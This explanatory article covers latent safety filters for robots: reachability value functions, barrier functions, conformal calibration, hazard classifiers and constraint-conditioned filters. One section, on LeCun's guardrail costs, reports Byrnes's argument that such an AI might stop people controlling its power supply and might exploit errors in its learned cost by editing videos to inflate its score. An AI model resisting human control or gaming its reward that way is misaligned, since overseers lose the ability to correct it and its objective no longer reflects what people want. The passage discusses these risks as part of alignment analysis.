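# Safety Filters and Constraints in the Latent Space of Learned World Models

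## What a latent safety filter is and what it builds on

A latent safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It uses a learned model of the world to check each action the controller proposes, and changes or replaces actions that would lead to harm. It is called "latent" because it runs this check on a compressed internal representation of the robot's camera images instead of on measured positions and speeds. Roboticists developed the method for hazards that people recognise at a glance but cannot easily write down as equations.

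The usual example comes from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles. The sweets stay in if the arm lifts the bag by its open end, but they pour onto the table if it grips the closed end and pulls up sharply. Anyone can recognize the spill in a photograph, but an engineer would need the position of every sweet to write it as a constraint, and the cameras cannot see the sweets while they are in the bag. Predicting the spill would also require equations for how a soft bag folds and how its contents slide. Collision avoidance, the traditional subject of robot safety, is much easier to write as a constraint because sensors can measure the distance between two cars.

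Timing makes the problem harder. For a short while after the yank, no sweets have fallen out, but slowing down or tilting the bag can no longer prevent a spill. A useful filter therefore has to act before anything looks wrong, and most of the mathematics in this field is used to work out when.

### The world model and the filter

A world model is a neural network, or several joined together, trained on recordings of what a robot saw and did. Its encoder turns the newest observation and the model's prediction of the current situation into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers. Its latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Because the encoder also receives the prediction, the latent state can hold information that a single image does not show, such as how fast an object is moving.

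In the simulations of Nakamura and colleagues, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, while the latent state contains only 544. Engineers don't assign meanings to these numbers; the network learns them in training. Two common training objectives contain no term for safety. One rewards the network for rebuilding the images from the latent state, so the latent state tends to keep information that helps with rebuilding. The other uses a ready-made image network (DINOv2 for the real bag) and trains only the dynamics model, which learns to predict how that network will encode the next frame.

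Feeding a predicted latent state back into the dynamics model with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead. A longer sequence of such predictions is called an imagined rollout. It lets engineers test the consequences of a yank without causing a real spill, provided that the recordings contain some yanks. For the bag, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of a person picking the bag up cleanly, and 150 of the person spilling it. They list this need for unsafe data among the method's limitations, since a filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict.

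The second ingredient, the safety filter, is older than world models and does not depend on them. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the many designs in use and found the same parts in all of them. The nominal policy does the task and can be a neural network, a hand-written planner, or a person with a remote control. A monitor checks whether the action proposed by the nominal policy is safe. A fallback policy, designed only to keep the system safe, can take over when needed. An intervention rule may hand control to the fallback policy or look for a safe action close to the proposed one.

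The safety argument is recursive. The monitor allows an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe from the state that action leads to. Suppose the fallback policy can keep the system safe from the starting state. If the next action passes the check, the same is true of the state that follows. If the action fails, the fallback policy takes over from a state where the previous check established that it can keep the system safe. This argument doesn't depend on the task, so an engineer can build the filter once and use it with any nominal policy.

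Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect safety filter, which blocks only the actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, still allows the best task performance that any safe controller could reach. They also say that engineers cannot compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but tend to be useless. For example, a robot can stay perfectly safe by never moving, and some early self-driving prototypes would take the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

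### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a known state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest safe set and the best fallback policy. It is simplest when the engineer knows the system's true state s and the function f that gives the next state, f(s, a), after action a.

The engineer begins by marking the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened. A margin function l(s) is negative inside this set and positive outside it. For collisions, it is usually the signed distance to the obstacle. A yes-or-no label would also mark the set, but a graded number helps with the next step. Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed that one can replace the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader with how close the pursuer gets. The best strategies for the graded game are also best for the original game.

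The safety value function V(s) applies the same idea. It is the lowest margin that the system will reach from s, now or at any later time, if it does its best to stay safe. The worst moment of a trajectory is either the present one or one still to come, which gives the equation

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The first term is the current margin. The second is the highest value the system can get at the next state by choosing its action. V(s) is the smaller of the two, so a state that looks safe now still has a low value if every action leads to a bad outcome later.

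The states with negative V form the unsafe set, from which failure is unavoidable. This set contains the failure set and is usually larger. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In every state, the best fallback policy picks the action with the highest V(f(s, a)). The simplest filter allows the nominal action whenever V at the resulting state is zero or more.

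A toy version of the bag example has four states, which are at rest, in a slow lift, yanked and spilled. From rest or a slow lift, the robot can put the bag down, lift it slowly or yank it. After a yank, every action leads to a spill, and a spill is permanent. The margins below are invented, and calmer states have higher numbers.

| State | Margin l | States the robot can reach next | Value V | Failure set | Unsafe set |
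|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | +3 | resting, lifted slowly, yanked | +3 | no | no |
| Lifted slowly | +2 | resting, lifted slowly, yanked | +2 | no | no |
| Yanked | +1 | spilled | −1 | no | yes |
| Spilled | −1 | spilled | −1 | yes | yes |

The calculation starts with V equal to the margin everywhere, then applies the equation to each state in turn. For the yanked state, this gives min{+1, −1}, which is −1. The slowly lifted bag gets min{+2, +3} and keeps its +2, because the robot can always put the bag down. A second pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. With more states between the yank and the spill, the negative value would move back one state per pass. A monitor that used only the margin would approve the yanked state, because its margin is +1, even though its value is −1, the same as that of a bag already empty.

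The starting point matters because the equation also holds if every state in the table has value −1. The resting bag would then get min{+3, −1} = −1, which wrongly marks it as unable to avoid failure. Starting from the margin and working backwards avoids this solution, but an algorithm that starts from arbitrary guesses, as a neural network does, is not guaranteed to avoid it.

Real systems also face disturbances such as wind or a worn motor. The robust version of the equation, which Hsu and colleagues use, adds an imaginary opponent who picks the worst disturbance after the robot has picked its action. Suppose that a passer-by could bump the arm during any slow lift and turn it into a yank. The value of the slow lift would then fall to −1 as well, and the bag would be safe only if it stayed on the table. This robustness can make a filter very cautious, and the engineer has to decide which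 disturbances to include in the model. Even a robust filter that is safe at every time step may still allow a failure between two steps, because the equation moves in discrete time.

The classical way to solve the equation for a system with continuous states is to lay a grid over all possible states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car on a race track, using a grid of about 159 million points over five state variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. As one would expect, the safe region shrinks away from the edge of the track as the car goes faster. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and on standard hardware the method stops being practical beyond about six. A latent state of 544 numbers, with only ten grid points for each, would need 10^544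 points, so latent filters have to approximate V by other means.

### Control barrier functions

The filter described so far leaves the nominal policy alone until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. It may switch back and forth near the boundary, which causes jerky motion. Control barrier functions allow earlier, gentler corrections.

In discrete time, a control barrier function is a function B of the state that meets two conditions. The states with B(s) of zero or more must not overlap with the failure set. And in each state there must be some action a for which

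B(f(s, a)) ≥ α B(s), where α is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1.

B can therefore fall by only a limited fraction at each step. After k steps it is still at least α^k times its starting value, so it never drops below zero if the start was safe. At run time, the filter searches the actions that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the nominal action.

The constant α sets how early the filter steps in. If we use the table's values V as B, the resting bag has B = 3, so with α = 0.5 the next state must have a value of at least 1.5. A slow lift (2) passes and a yank (−1) does not. With α = 0.9 the requirement rises to 2.7, and the filter forbids even the slow lift. With α = 0 it permits any action that stays out of the unsafe set, like the switching filter. Real robots take much smaller steps than in this toy example, so a high α usually makes the robot approach the boundary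 slowly rather than preventing it from moving, but the same tension between caution and completing the task remains.

V can serve as a barrier function beyond this example. By its defining equation, V(s) is never larger than the best V the robot can reach in one step, so some action always keeps V from falling. Where V is zero or positive, keeping it level satisfies the inequality for any permitted α. Inside the unsafe set, keeping V level may not be enough. The yanked bag has V = −1, and with α = 0.5 the inequality would require a next value of at least −0.5, but the only state available has −1. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who use V as a barrier function therefore impose the inequality only where V is zero or more. The safe set stays just as safe, but the restricted inequality no longer pulls a system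 back towards the safe set if it starts outside, as an ordinary barrier function would.

Most barrier functions, however, are not V. A given hazard has one safety value function, which marks out the largest safe set. It may have many valid barrier functions, and Wang and colleagues point out that the safe sets of these functions are often smaller. An engineer who knows the dynamics can sometimes construct a barrier function by hand with almost no computation, but no general recipe exists, and the common constructions have trouble with limits on how hard the motors can push. An engineer who already has V does not need to search for a barrier function. But whether a V learned by a neural network is smooth enough to serve as B depends a good deal on how the engineer trained the margin function.

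### Conformal calibration

Everything above assumes that V is exact, but a learned value function is approximate, so the true boundary of the unsafe set may not lie at V = 0. Conformal calibration uses data to choose an alarm threshold at which the filter misses no more than a chosen share of real hazards. It requires no assumption about how accurate the learned function is.

Suppose a monitor gives every situation a hazard score, with higher scores for more danger. (With a safety value function, the score would be −V.) An engineer collects 99 situations that ended in failure, none of them used in training, and sorts their scores. To miss at most 5% of hazards, the engineer sets the threshold at the 5th smallest score, and the monitor raises an alarm at that score or above. If a new hazard is the same kind of situation as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places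 in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5% chance of happening.

With n recorded hazards and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states the same rule with the ranking reversed. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 recorded hazards. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest score among them; with fewer, only a monitor that always sounds the alarm meets the target.

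So few examples suffice because the guarantee is weaker than it first sounds. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, take the case of 30 recorded dangers. Even if a fixed warning system catches all 30, this does not prove with high confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, because a system that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 about one time in five. The conformal guarantee is an average over both the draw of the calibration examples and the new hazard. An engineer with an unlucky set of 30 may therefore get a threshold that misses more than 5% of hazards, and will have no way to tell.

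The guarantee assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is less demanding than the usual assumption that all examples are independent. Luo and colleagues describe a driver-warning system calibrated on snippets from many different traffic scenes and then used throughout one new scene. Snippets from the new scene resemble one another, so they are not independent, but each one on its own is exchangeable with the calibration set. The guarantee therefore applies to each snippet separately, and misses could still come in clusters. That may be acceptable to an individual driver, who will probably never face more than one such emergency, but it may worry the operator of a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, the team found little correlation between failures.

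Exchangeability is also easy to lose. If an engineer records spills with one kind of bag and then lets the robot handle a stiffer kind, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only misses, not false alarms. If the scores are pure noise, the rule still meets the 5% limit on misses by setting the threshold so low that the alarm sounds nearly all the time. Luo and colleagues had useful scores, and in many of their driving and robotic grasping tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm.

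### From known dynamics to world models

The modern computational form of reachability goes back to Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They proved that the solution of a certain differential equation describes exactly the states from which an opponent can force a system into a forbidden region, and they released software to compute it. In their air traffic example, two aircraft are "in collision" when they are within five miles of each other. The set of dangerous positions stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards. The method required known equations of motion and few state variables. Problems with up to three variables ran interactively, and they described those with four or five as "slow but feasible".

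Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, can handle far more variables, but its standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the single worst moment. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a discount that gives the present margin a little extra weight against the future. With the discount, each pass of the calculation brings any two candidate value functions closer together, so only one solution remains and the calculation approaches it from any starting guess. This rules out the false solution in which a resting bag is doomed. They checked the learned values against exact and grid-based answers on small problems, then applied the method to simulated systems with 18 state variables. *Formalizing the Relationship between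 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grants that the approach scales to higher dimensions but describes the discounting as "ad hoc". A larger drawback is that a filter built on a neural network's estimate of V has no guarantee of its own, as Hsu and colleagues stress, whereas a grid solution comes with a theory of how its error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

These methods still needed a hand-defined state, plus a simulator or a set of equations. Other researchers worked on safety in learned latent spaces. Latent shielding (2021) used a learning agent's world model to predict where its actions would lead, and rejected those predicted to end in a violation. LS3, by Wilcox and colleagues (2022), learned safe sets in a latent space for tasks that a robot repeats. It was task-specific and needed to interact with the environment during training. *In-Distribution Barrier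 Functions*, by Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), was designed to avoid these limitations.

Their filter learns only from recordings of safe behaviour, so they have to generate the examples of unsafe states it needs. They train a network to imitate the recorded demonstrations, select actions to which that network assigns low probability, and use a learned latent dynamics model to predict the state one step after each action. They label these predicted states unsafe and train a barrier function to be negative on them and positive on the recorded data. As far as the team knew, this was the first use of control barrier functions to filter a policy in a learned latent space, and it made two simulated, camera-driven tasks considerably safer. Because the filter treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, engineers don't have to stage accidents, but it also doesn't distinguish a spill from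 a harmless new situation and steers away from both.

Nakamura and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a paper for the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2025. They kept the equation for V and the discount from reachability. They replaced the known state with the latent state of a world model, and the simulator with imagined rollouts. For the margin function, they trained a classifier on images that a person had labelled as failures or not. This allows the hazard to be something specific, such as a spill or a toppled block, without anyone having to write equations for it.

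## Defining a hazard by labelled examples

An engineer can write a margin function for collisions by hand, but has to learn one for spills from examples. Nakamura and colleagues start with images labelled as safe or as failures. The encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a small neural network, the failure classifier, turns z into a number l(z). Training pushes l(z) above zero for the safe images and below zero for the failures. The learned failure set consists of all latent states with l(z) < 0, including those that match none of the labelled images.

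The classifier can be very small because the encoder has already turned the pixels into a more useful form. In a simulated driving task, two layers with 16 hidden units were enough. The classifier for the bag of Skittles had two layers with 788 hidden units.

### The loss function

The classifier learns by minimising a hinge loss:

L = (1/N_safe) Σ max(0, δ − l(z)) over the safe images + (1/N_fail) Σ max(0, δ + l(z)) over the failures.

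Here N_safe and N_fail are the numbers of safe and failure images, and δ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A safe image adds nothing to the loss if l(z) is at least δ, and a failure image adds nothing if l(z) is at most −δ. With δ = 1, the penalty for a score of +0.3 is 0.7 if the image is safe and 1.3 if it shows a failure.

A positive δ rules out a useless solution in which the network gives every image a score of zero. That network would have a perfect loss if δ were zero, but it has a loss of 2 when δ = 1. The separate averages also matter because failures are usually rare. With 10,000 safe images and 500 failures, each failure counts 20 times as much as each safe image.

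Once a score has the right sign and a magnitude of at least δ, the loss no longer depends on it. A bag at rest and a bag that is starting to tip can therefore both score +δ, whereas their signed distances would differ. This matters little to a filter that only checks signs, but it is a problem for control barrier functions. Some teams smooth the classifier for this reason. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), for example, adds a penalty on the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples.

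*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs that use the labels at different points. The first trains the classifier on top of a finished world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the bag. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training. The third trains a second encoder on the labels alone and runs it beside the world model. In the first design, a new hazard requires only new labels, a new classifier and a new value function, provided that the recordings already cover it. But the encoder was trained without the labels, so it may have discarded information needed to recognise the hazard.

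### The candy-bag recordings

Two cameras filmed the 1,300 bag trajectories, including the 150 deliberate spills, at 15 frames a second, and the team labelled the images by hand for visible failures.

Annotators label single images, not whole trajectories. A recording of a spill therefore begins with many images labelled safe, including those just after the yank, when the spill is already unavoidable. Annotators only have to spot sweets on a table, which is much easier than judging whether a spill is unavoidable. In a simulated task with blocks, the trained classifier likewise flagged only the last step of a 28-step sequence that ended with two toppled blocks. The value function is used to find the earlier point of no return.

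The dataset needs some spills for two reasons. Without them, the second half of the loss is empty, and a classifier that scores everything +δ fits the data perfectly. The world model also needs to be trained on spills, or its imagined yanks will probably end with the sweets still in the bag, leaving even an excellent classifier with nothing to flag. Photographs of spills from another source could help the classifier, but they would not teach the world model which motions cause a spill.

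Staging 150 spills is acceptable when it wastes only a few bags of sweets, but staging injuries would not be. One alternative is to collect failures in simulation. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) ran an existing robot policy in cluttered simulated scenes without a safety filter. Of the 5,000 trajectories, 88.6% contained at least one safety violation, so they didn't have to provoke accidents. Collecting the trajectories took about five days on one graphics processor. However, somebody has to build a simulator that handles the hazard, and engineers turned to world models in the first place because soft bags and loose sweets are hard to simulate.

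### Who labels the images, and where they draw the line

Labelling takes almost no effort in a simulator because the position of every object is available. Nakamura and colleagues counted a block as fallen once it tilted to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the table surface, which is about 33 degrees from upright.

On a real robot, a sensor can sometimes supply the labels. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and used a thermal camera to label 180 recordings automatically. An image counted as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the thermal picture passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate, and a failure meant more than five grains of rice had visibly left the bottle.

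The choice of these cut-offs affects both the filter and its reported results. A plate with five grains on it counts as clean, so these labels do not train the filter to prevent a five-grain spill. A pan averaging 71°C counts as safe even if one corner is much hotter.

The definition of failure can greatly affect the results. When Nakamura and colleagues tested the bag filter, they counted a single lost sweet as a failure. In 15 filtered lifts by a policy they had deliberately trained on bad grasps, sweets fell out four times, a failure rate of 27%. Three of those times, only one sweet fell, so the rate would have been 7% if they had counted only losses of two or more. Two filters' failure rates are therefore hard to compare unless both teams defined failure the same way.

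Nakamura and colleagues suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, could take over the labelling. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 500 simulated images, half of which showed failures. Each model received two camera views and a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle", and had to judge whether the robot had touched or disturbed the object, directly or through something else it had moved. The results for five of the models show the range:

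| Model | Failures it caught | Safe images it labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy hides the problem, since Qwen3-VL-8B was right half the time by labelling every image safe. Most of the models erred towards labelling unsafe images safe, which is the worse error for a safety filter. If a model misses the same kind of failure every time, a classifier trained on its labels will learn that this kind of failure is safe, and more images will not correct it. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models they tested might serve as rough annotators but should not define the failure set by themselves. They trained their own filter on distances from the simulator.

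### Hazards that are hard to label

The method works best for harm that shows up in a single image, soon after its cause, and that everybody would call harm, such as spilled sweets or toppled blocks.

Some harm is invisible to the robot's cameras. A thermal camera can be used to label the overheated wax during training, but if the robot has only a colour camera when it works, the classifier has to estimate the temperature from how the wax looks. Contact can also be hard to see, because from one viewpoint an arm touching a bottle may look the same as an arm passing in front of it. Tabbara and colleagues name this ambiguity as the main reason for their filter's failures in tasks where the robot had to avoid objects.

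Delayed harm is also hard to label. Tabbara and colleagues mention a robot that puts a heavy item on a fragile surface or leaves a container unstable. The surface may collapse an hour later, after the robot has stopped recording. An engineer can instead label the precursor as the failure, for example by marking every image in which a container is too near the edge. But then someone has to decide how near is too near, which means writing a rule by hand again.

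The safety value function records only the lowest margin on a trajectory, so it does not add up cumulative damage. If a light knock against a cupboard door has a margin of +0.2, ten such knocks also give a value of +0.2, even if the tenth breaks the hinge. The textbook remedy is to add the number of knocks to the state and label any state whose count exceeds a limit as a failure. A latent filter would need that count in its latent state, but the usual training objectives do little to make the world model encode it unless the wear shows in the images.

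Constraints on the order of events have a similar problem, since a single image may not show what came before. Tabbara and colleagues had a robot stack coloured blocks in a prescribed order. They split the task into stages and gave the filter a new constraint at each stage, such as "grasp the red cube". This works as long as something outside the filter can detect when a stage is finished, as the simulator did in their experiments.

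Some hazards depend on the owner. One person doesn't mind if a cleaning robot drives over the rug, and another does. A classifier can easily learn to recognise the rug, but a fixed label for driving over it will be right in only one of the two homes. The filter therefore needs a way to change its constraint after training.

### Changing the constraint with a picture

An ordinary latent filter needs a new value function whenever its constraint changes, a limitation that Nakamura and colleagues list for their method. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one value function that takes the constraint as an extra input. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid. The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c, and the filter keeps the robot away from states that resemble z_c.

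This requires a measure of resemblance. The team found that comparing raw latent states worked badly, because two images can be alike in ways that have nothing to do with the hazard. They therefore trained a small network, the failure projector p, which maps each latent state to a shorter list of numbers. They trained it on pairs of images, each pair with a similarity score. In a simulated driving task, the score fell as the distance between the car's positions in the two images grew. For a real arm sweeping sweets across a table, the score depended on where the sweets appeared in the image.

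The margin function is then

l(z; z_c) = −sim(p(z), p(z_c)),

where sim is cosine similarity. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A state identical to the user's picture has a margin of −1, and the margin rises as the resemblance fades. Any state with a margin of τ or less belongs to the failure set, so a higher τ makes the forbidden region larger.

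The team sets τ by conformal calibration. It collects held-out pairs of images that the user judges to show the same failure and computes the margin for each pair. It then applies the ranking rule described earlier, but in reverse order because low margins indicate the hazard. For the real arm, the team allowed a 10% miss rate, so a new pair of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold.

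Training takes place in the world model's imagination. For each imagined rollout, the algorithm draws one recorded image as the starting point and another as the outcome to avoid, and encodes both. It then tries out actions for up to 30 steps and updates the value function with the familiar equation, in which the constraint now comes along as a second input:

V(z; z_c) = min{ l(z; z_c), max over a of V(f(z, a); z_c) }.

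In practice, the team adds the discount described earlier. Any recorded image can serve as the hazard, so the network trains on many constraints and learns to interpolate between them.

The threshold τ does not appear in this equation, and the team proved that it doesn't need to. Subtracting τ from every margin lowers both terms inside the minimum by τ, so the solution also drops by τ. The states that are unsafe at threshold τ are therefore exactly those with V(z; z_c) < τ. A user who wants more distance from the hazard can recalibrate τ without retraining. However, the proof assumes an exact value function, and the conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The team applies the threshold to a learned V and assumes its errors are small.

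In the driving task, the team could compute the true unsafe set on a grid. They tested AnySafe with 50 constraint images and compared it with a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle. The two distinguished safe states from unsafe ones almost equally well, with F1 scores (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) of 0.971 and 0.980. From 250 starting states where safety was possible, AnySafe's fallback policy kept the car out of the failure set 92% of the time, compared with 91% for the fixed filter.

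Removing the projector raised the share of unsafe states that the filter passed as safe from 8% to 48%. But the projector belongs only in the margin function. When the team also gave the value function projected states instead of full latent states, the fallback policy's success rate fell from 92% to 50%. The projection had kept the car's position but dropped its heading, which determines whether the car can still turn away.

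Calibrating the threshold for a larger distance also kept the car farther from the forbidden position, as intended. With the same value function and thresholds calibrated on pairs of images less than 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres apart, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

On the real arm, the team replayed 30 recorded sweeps toward the area shown in the user's picture. With AnySafe on, the sweets were inside the forbidden area in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The team also trained three ordinary latent filters, each for one fixed area, and then chose a picture of a spot between two of those areas. AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three other filters did.

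These tests changed where things must not go, but never the kind of harm. Since the projector learned to compare positions, a picture of a broken plate would probably give the filter only the plate's position. The team also says that the method works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data, and that the projector needs many similarity labels.

### Changing the constraint with words

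An owner may not have a picture of the unwanted outcome, and may find it easier to say "don't drive over the rug". *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot's filter that accepts such commands. The filter uses known equations of motion rather than a learned world model, and its state consists of the robot's position and heading.

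When a command arrives, a vision-language model draws a box around the object mentioned in the command. The system uses a depth camera to locate this box on the floor and adds the area to the failure set. It then recomputes the value function, starting from the old one rather than from the margin function. This saves time because a new forbidden area changes only the values near it. The failure set can only grow. Withdrawing a constraint would probably require recomputing the value function from scratch, because values that are too low can satisfy the equation and persist, like those of the resting bag that was wrongly counted as doomed.

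In simulated homes, the same planner without the filter drove into forbidden areas even when it had information about them, while the filtered robot stayed out and still reached its goal. Speed mattered because one update took about 3 seconds. A command to avoid a workout area, given 12 seconds into a run, came too late for the filter to keep the robot out completely, but the filter still steered it away as fast as possible.

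The wording of the command also affected the size of the area the system marked as hazardous. The marked area was 0.83 times the size of the real one after "avoid the floormat and weights", but four times too large after "avoid the exercise station", when it covered most of the room. The vaguer command made the robot too cautious in this case, but a box around the wrong object would leave the real hazard unmarked.

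Santos and colleagues' approach suits hazards that are places on a floor plan. Because the state has few variables, the team can compute the value function accurately, and most of the uncertainty lies in whether the vision-language model has found the right object. The approach does not suit a hazard such as "lifting the bag by the wrong end", which is not a region of the floor. AnySafe, which works on latent states, could in principle handle such a hazard if its projector had learned a suitable measure of similarity.

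Tabbara and colleagues tried to combine written constraints with a value function that works from camera images. The value function uses features from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. This network encodes the images and the written constraint together, so the same scene can have different safety values under different constraints. The team trained the filter by trial and error in a simulator rather than in a world model.

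In one task, the robot had to carry a block past objects it was constrained to avoid. The filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but it also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. Poor vision cannot fully explain the remaining collisions, because a version that received the exact position of every object also collided in 46% of runs.

The filter responded to the wording of the constraint. When the controller steered the arm towards an object that the constraint didn't mention, the arm touched it in 74% of runs. When the constraint named the object, this fell to 26%. With objects that weren't in the filter's training data, the arm touched the named object in 52% of runs, so the filter transferred only partly to new objects.

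The team also gave the filter instructions that did not match the scene, such as to grasp a cube of a certain colour when there were only cylinders. In 64% of runs, the robot grasped only cylinders of the right colour. The team points out that whether the filter should refuse or pick the closest match depends on what the user meant.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed something similar for AI systems in general. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of different actions and picks the actions with the lowest cost. Part of this cost comes from an "intrinsic cost" module, which the designers fix in advance and the agent cannot change. The module takes the current state or a predicted one and returns a number for how bad it is, which would be high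 near a fire, for example. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) used the name "guardrail objective" for "immutable objective terms that ensure safety".

A guardrail cost and a margin function both score predicted states, but the system uses the scores differently. As *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* explains, the agent minimises the sum of its costs over time. Unless the guardrail terms have an enormous weight, a big enough gain on the task can offset a short violation. A safety filter's decision is based on the worst moment, and it can block an action however useful that action is. In the blocks experiment, the training reward for Nakamura and colleagues' nominal policy included a penalty for toppling blocks, but the policy still toppled them in 36% of runs.

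LeCun's paper gives examples of what the intrinsic cost might include but no method for writing it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to write one for a very capable AI. Some of LeCun's examples could backfire, because an AI that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply.

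LeCun also suggests costs that would make the agent care about people. Byrnes guesses that, to build them, people would score video frames on questions such as whether a person nearby is in pain, and a network would learn to predict the scores. The designers would then freeze the network and install it as part of the cost. Nakamura and colleagues defined a spill in essentially the same way.

Byrnes expects a cost learned from labelled examples to go wrong because the network will have to score situations very different from those examples. The agent also needs a critic, a network that estimates the future cost of a plan, and the critic will have to judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes both problems worse. The agent searches for the lowest cost, so if the network gives a strange situation too low a cost, the search is likely to find it. Byrnes imagines an AI that discovers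 it can get excellent scores by watching films of happy people, and then edits the films until odd textures improve the scores further. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module is differentiable, so the agent can follow the slope of the cost towards better actions. Following that slope could also lead the agent to errors in the cost.

One reader replied that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's latent variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might help the network to generalise, but thought that it could make labelling much harder, because latent variables may also encode how the AI is thinking about a scene, and people would somehow have to label that as good or bad. Another question in the exchange was how a fixed cost can keep working when the meaning of the latent variables changes as the world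 model learns. A commenter suggested that the world model should learn slowly enough for people and safety measures to keep up. Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the world model before they compute the filter, so the robot learns nothing new about the world while it works.

Byrnes also asked LeCun to say publicly whether the problem was worth working on. LeCun (2024) still described the goal as "steerable and safe" systems in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. Byrnes has kept working on the problem, and in December 2025 published the post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*.

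The objection is weaker for a robot's safety filter, but it still applies. The nominal policy normally doesn't take the filter into account, so it doesn't select for states that the classifier wrongly scores as safe. But the fallback policy picks the action with the highest safety value, so in an unfamiliar latent state it can select an action whose value is mistakenly high. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising an AI for leaving familiar situations, but expects the obvious versions to cripple its ability to learn and do research. Engineers can accept this restriction much more easily for a robot that lifts bags of sweets, because it doesn't need to do research.

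## Computing which latent states lead to failure

The failure classifier detects a spill only once there are sweets on the table. To find the earlier states from which the robot can no longer avoid a spill, an engineer has to solve the equation for the safety value function over latent states. Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution using reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the physical robot doesn't have to move.

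### The latent equation

For a latent state z, the equation is

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] },

where l(z) is the classifier's score, z′ is the latent state that the dynamics model predicts after action a, and E is an average over its predictions. The equation needs an average because some world models predict a range of possible next states, each with a probability, instead of a single one. A camera cannot see how the sweets lie inside the bag, for example, so the same lift may end in more than one way.

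Averaging over possible next states can hide a danger. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state with value +0.8 or one with value −0.4. The average is +0.2, so a filter would allow the action even though half of its outcomes are doomed. As stricter options, Nakamura and colleagues mention sampling several possible next states and keeping the lowest value, or using a risk measure such as the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. They used the plain average, as did Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, who list it among their filter's limitations. A world model that predicts only one next state needs no average, but it cannot show that the real bag might behave in two ways.

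The version that the team actually trains on includes the discount γ, a number slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

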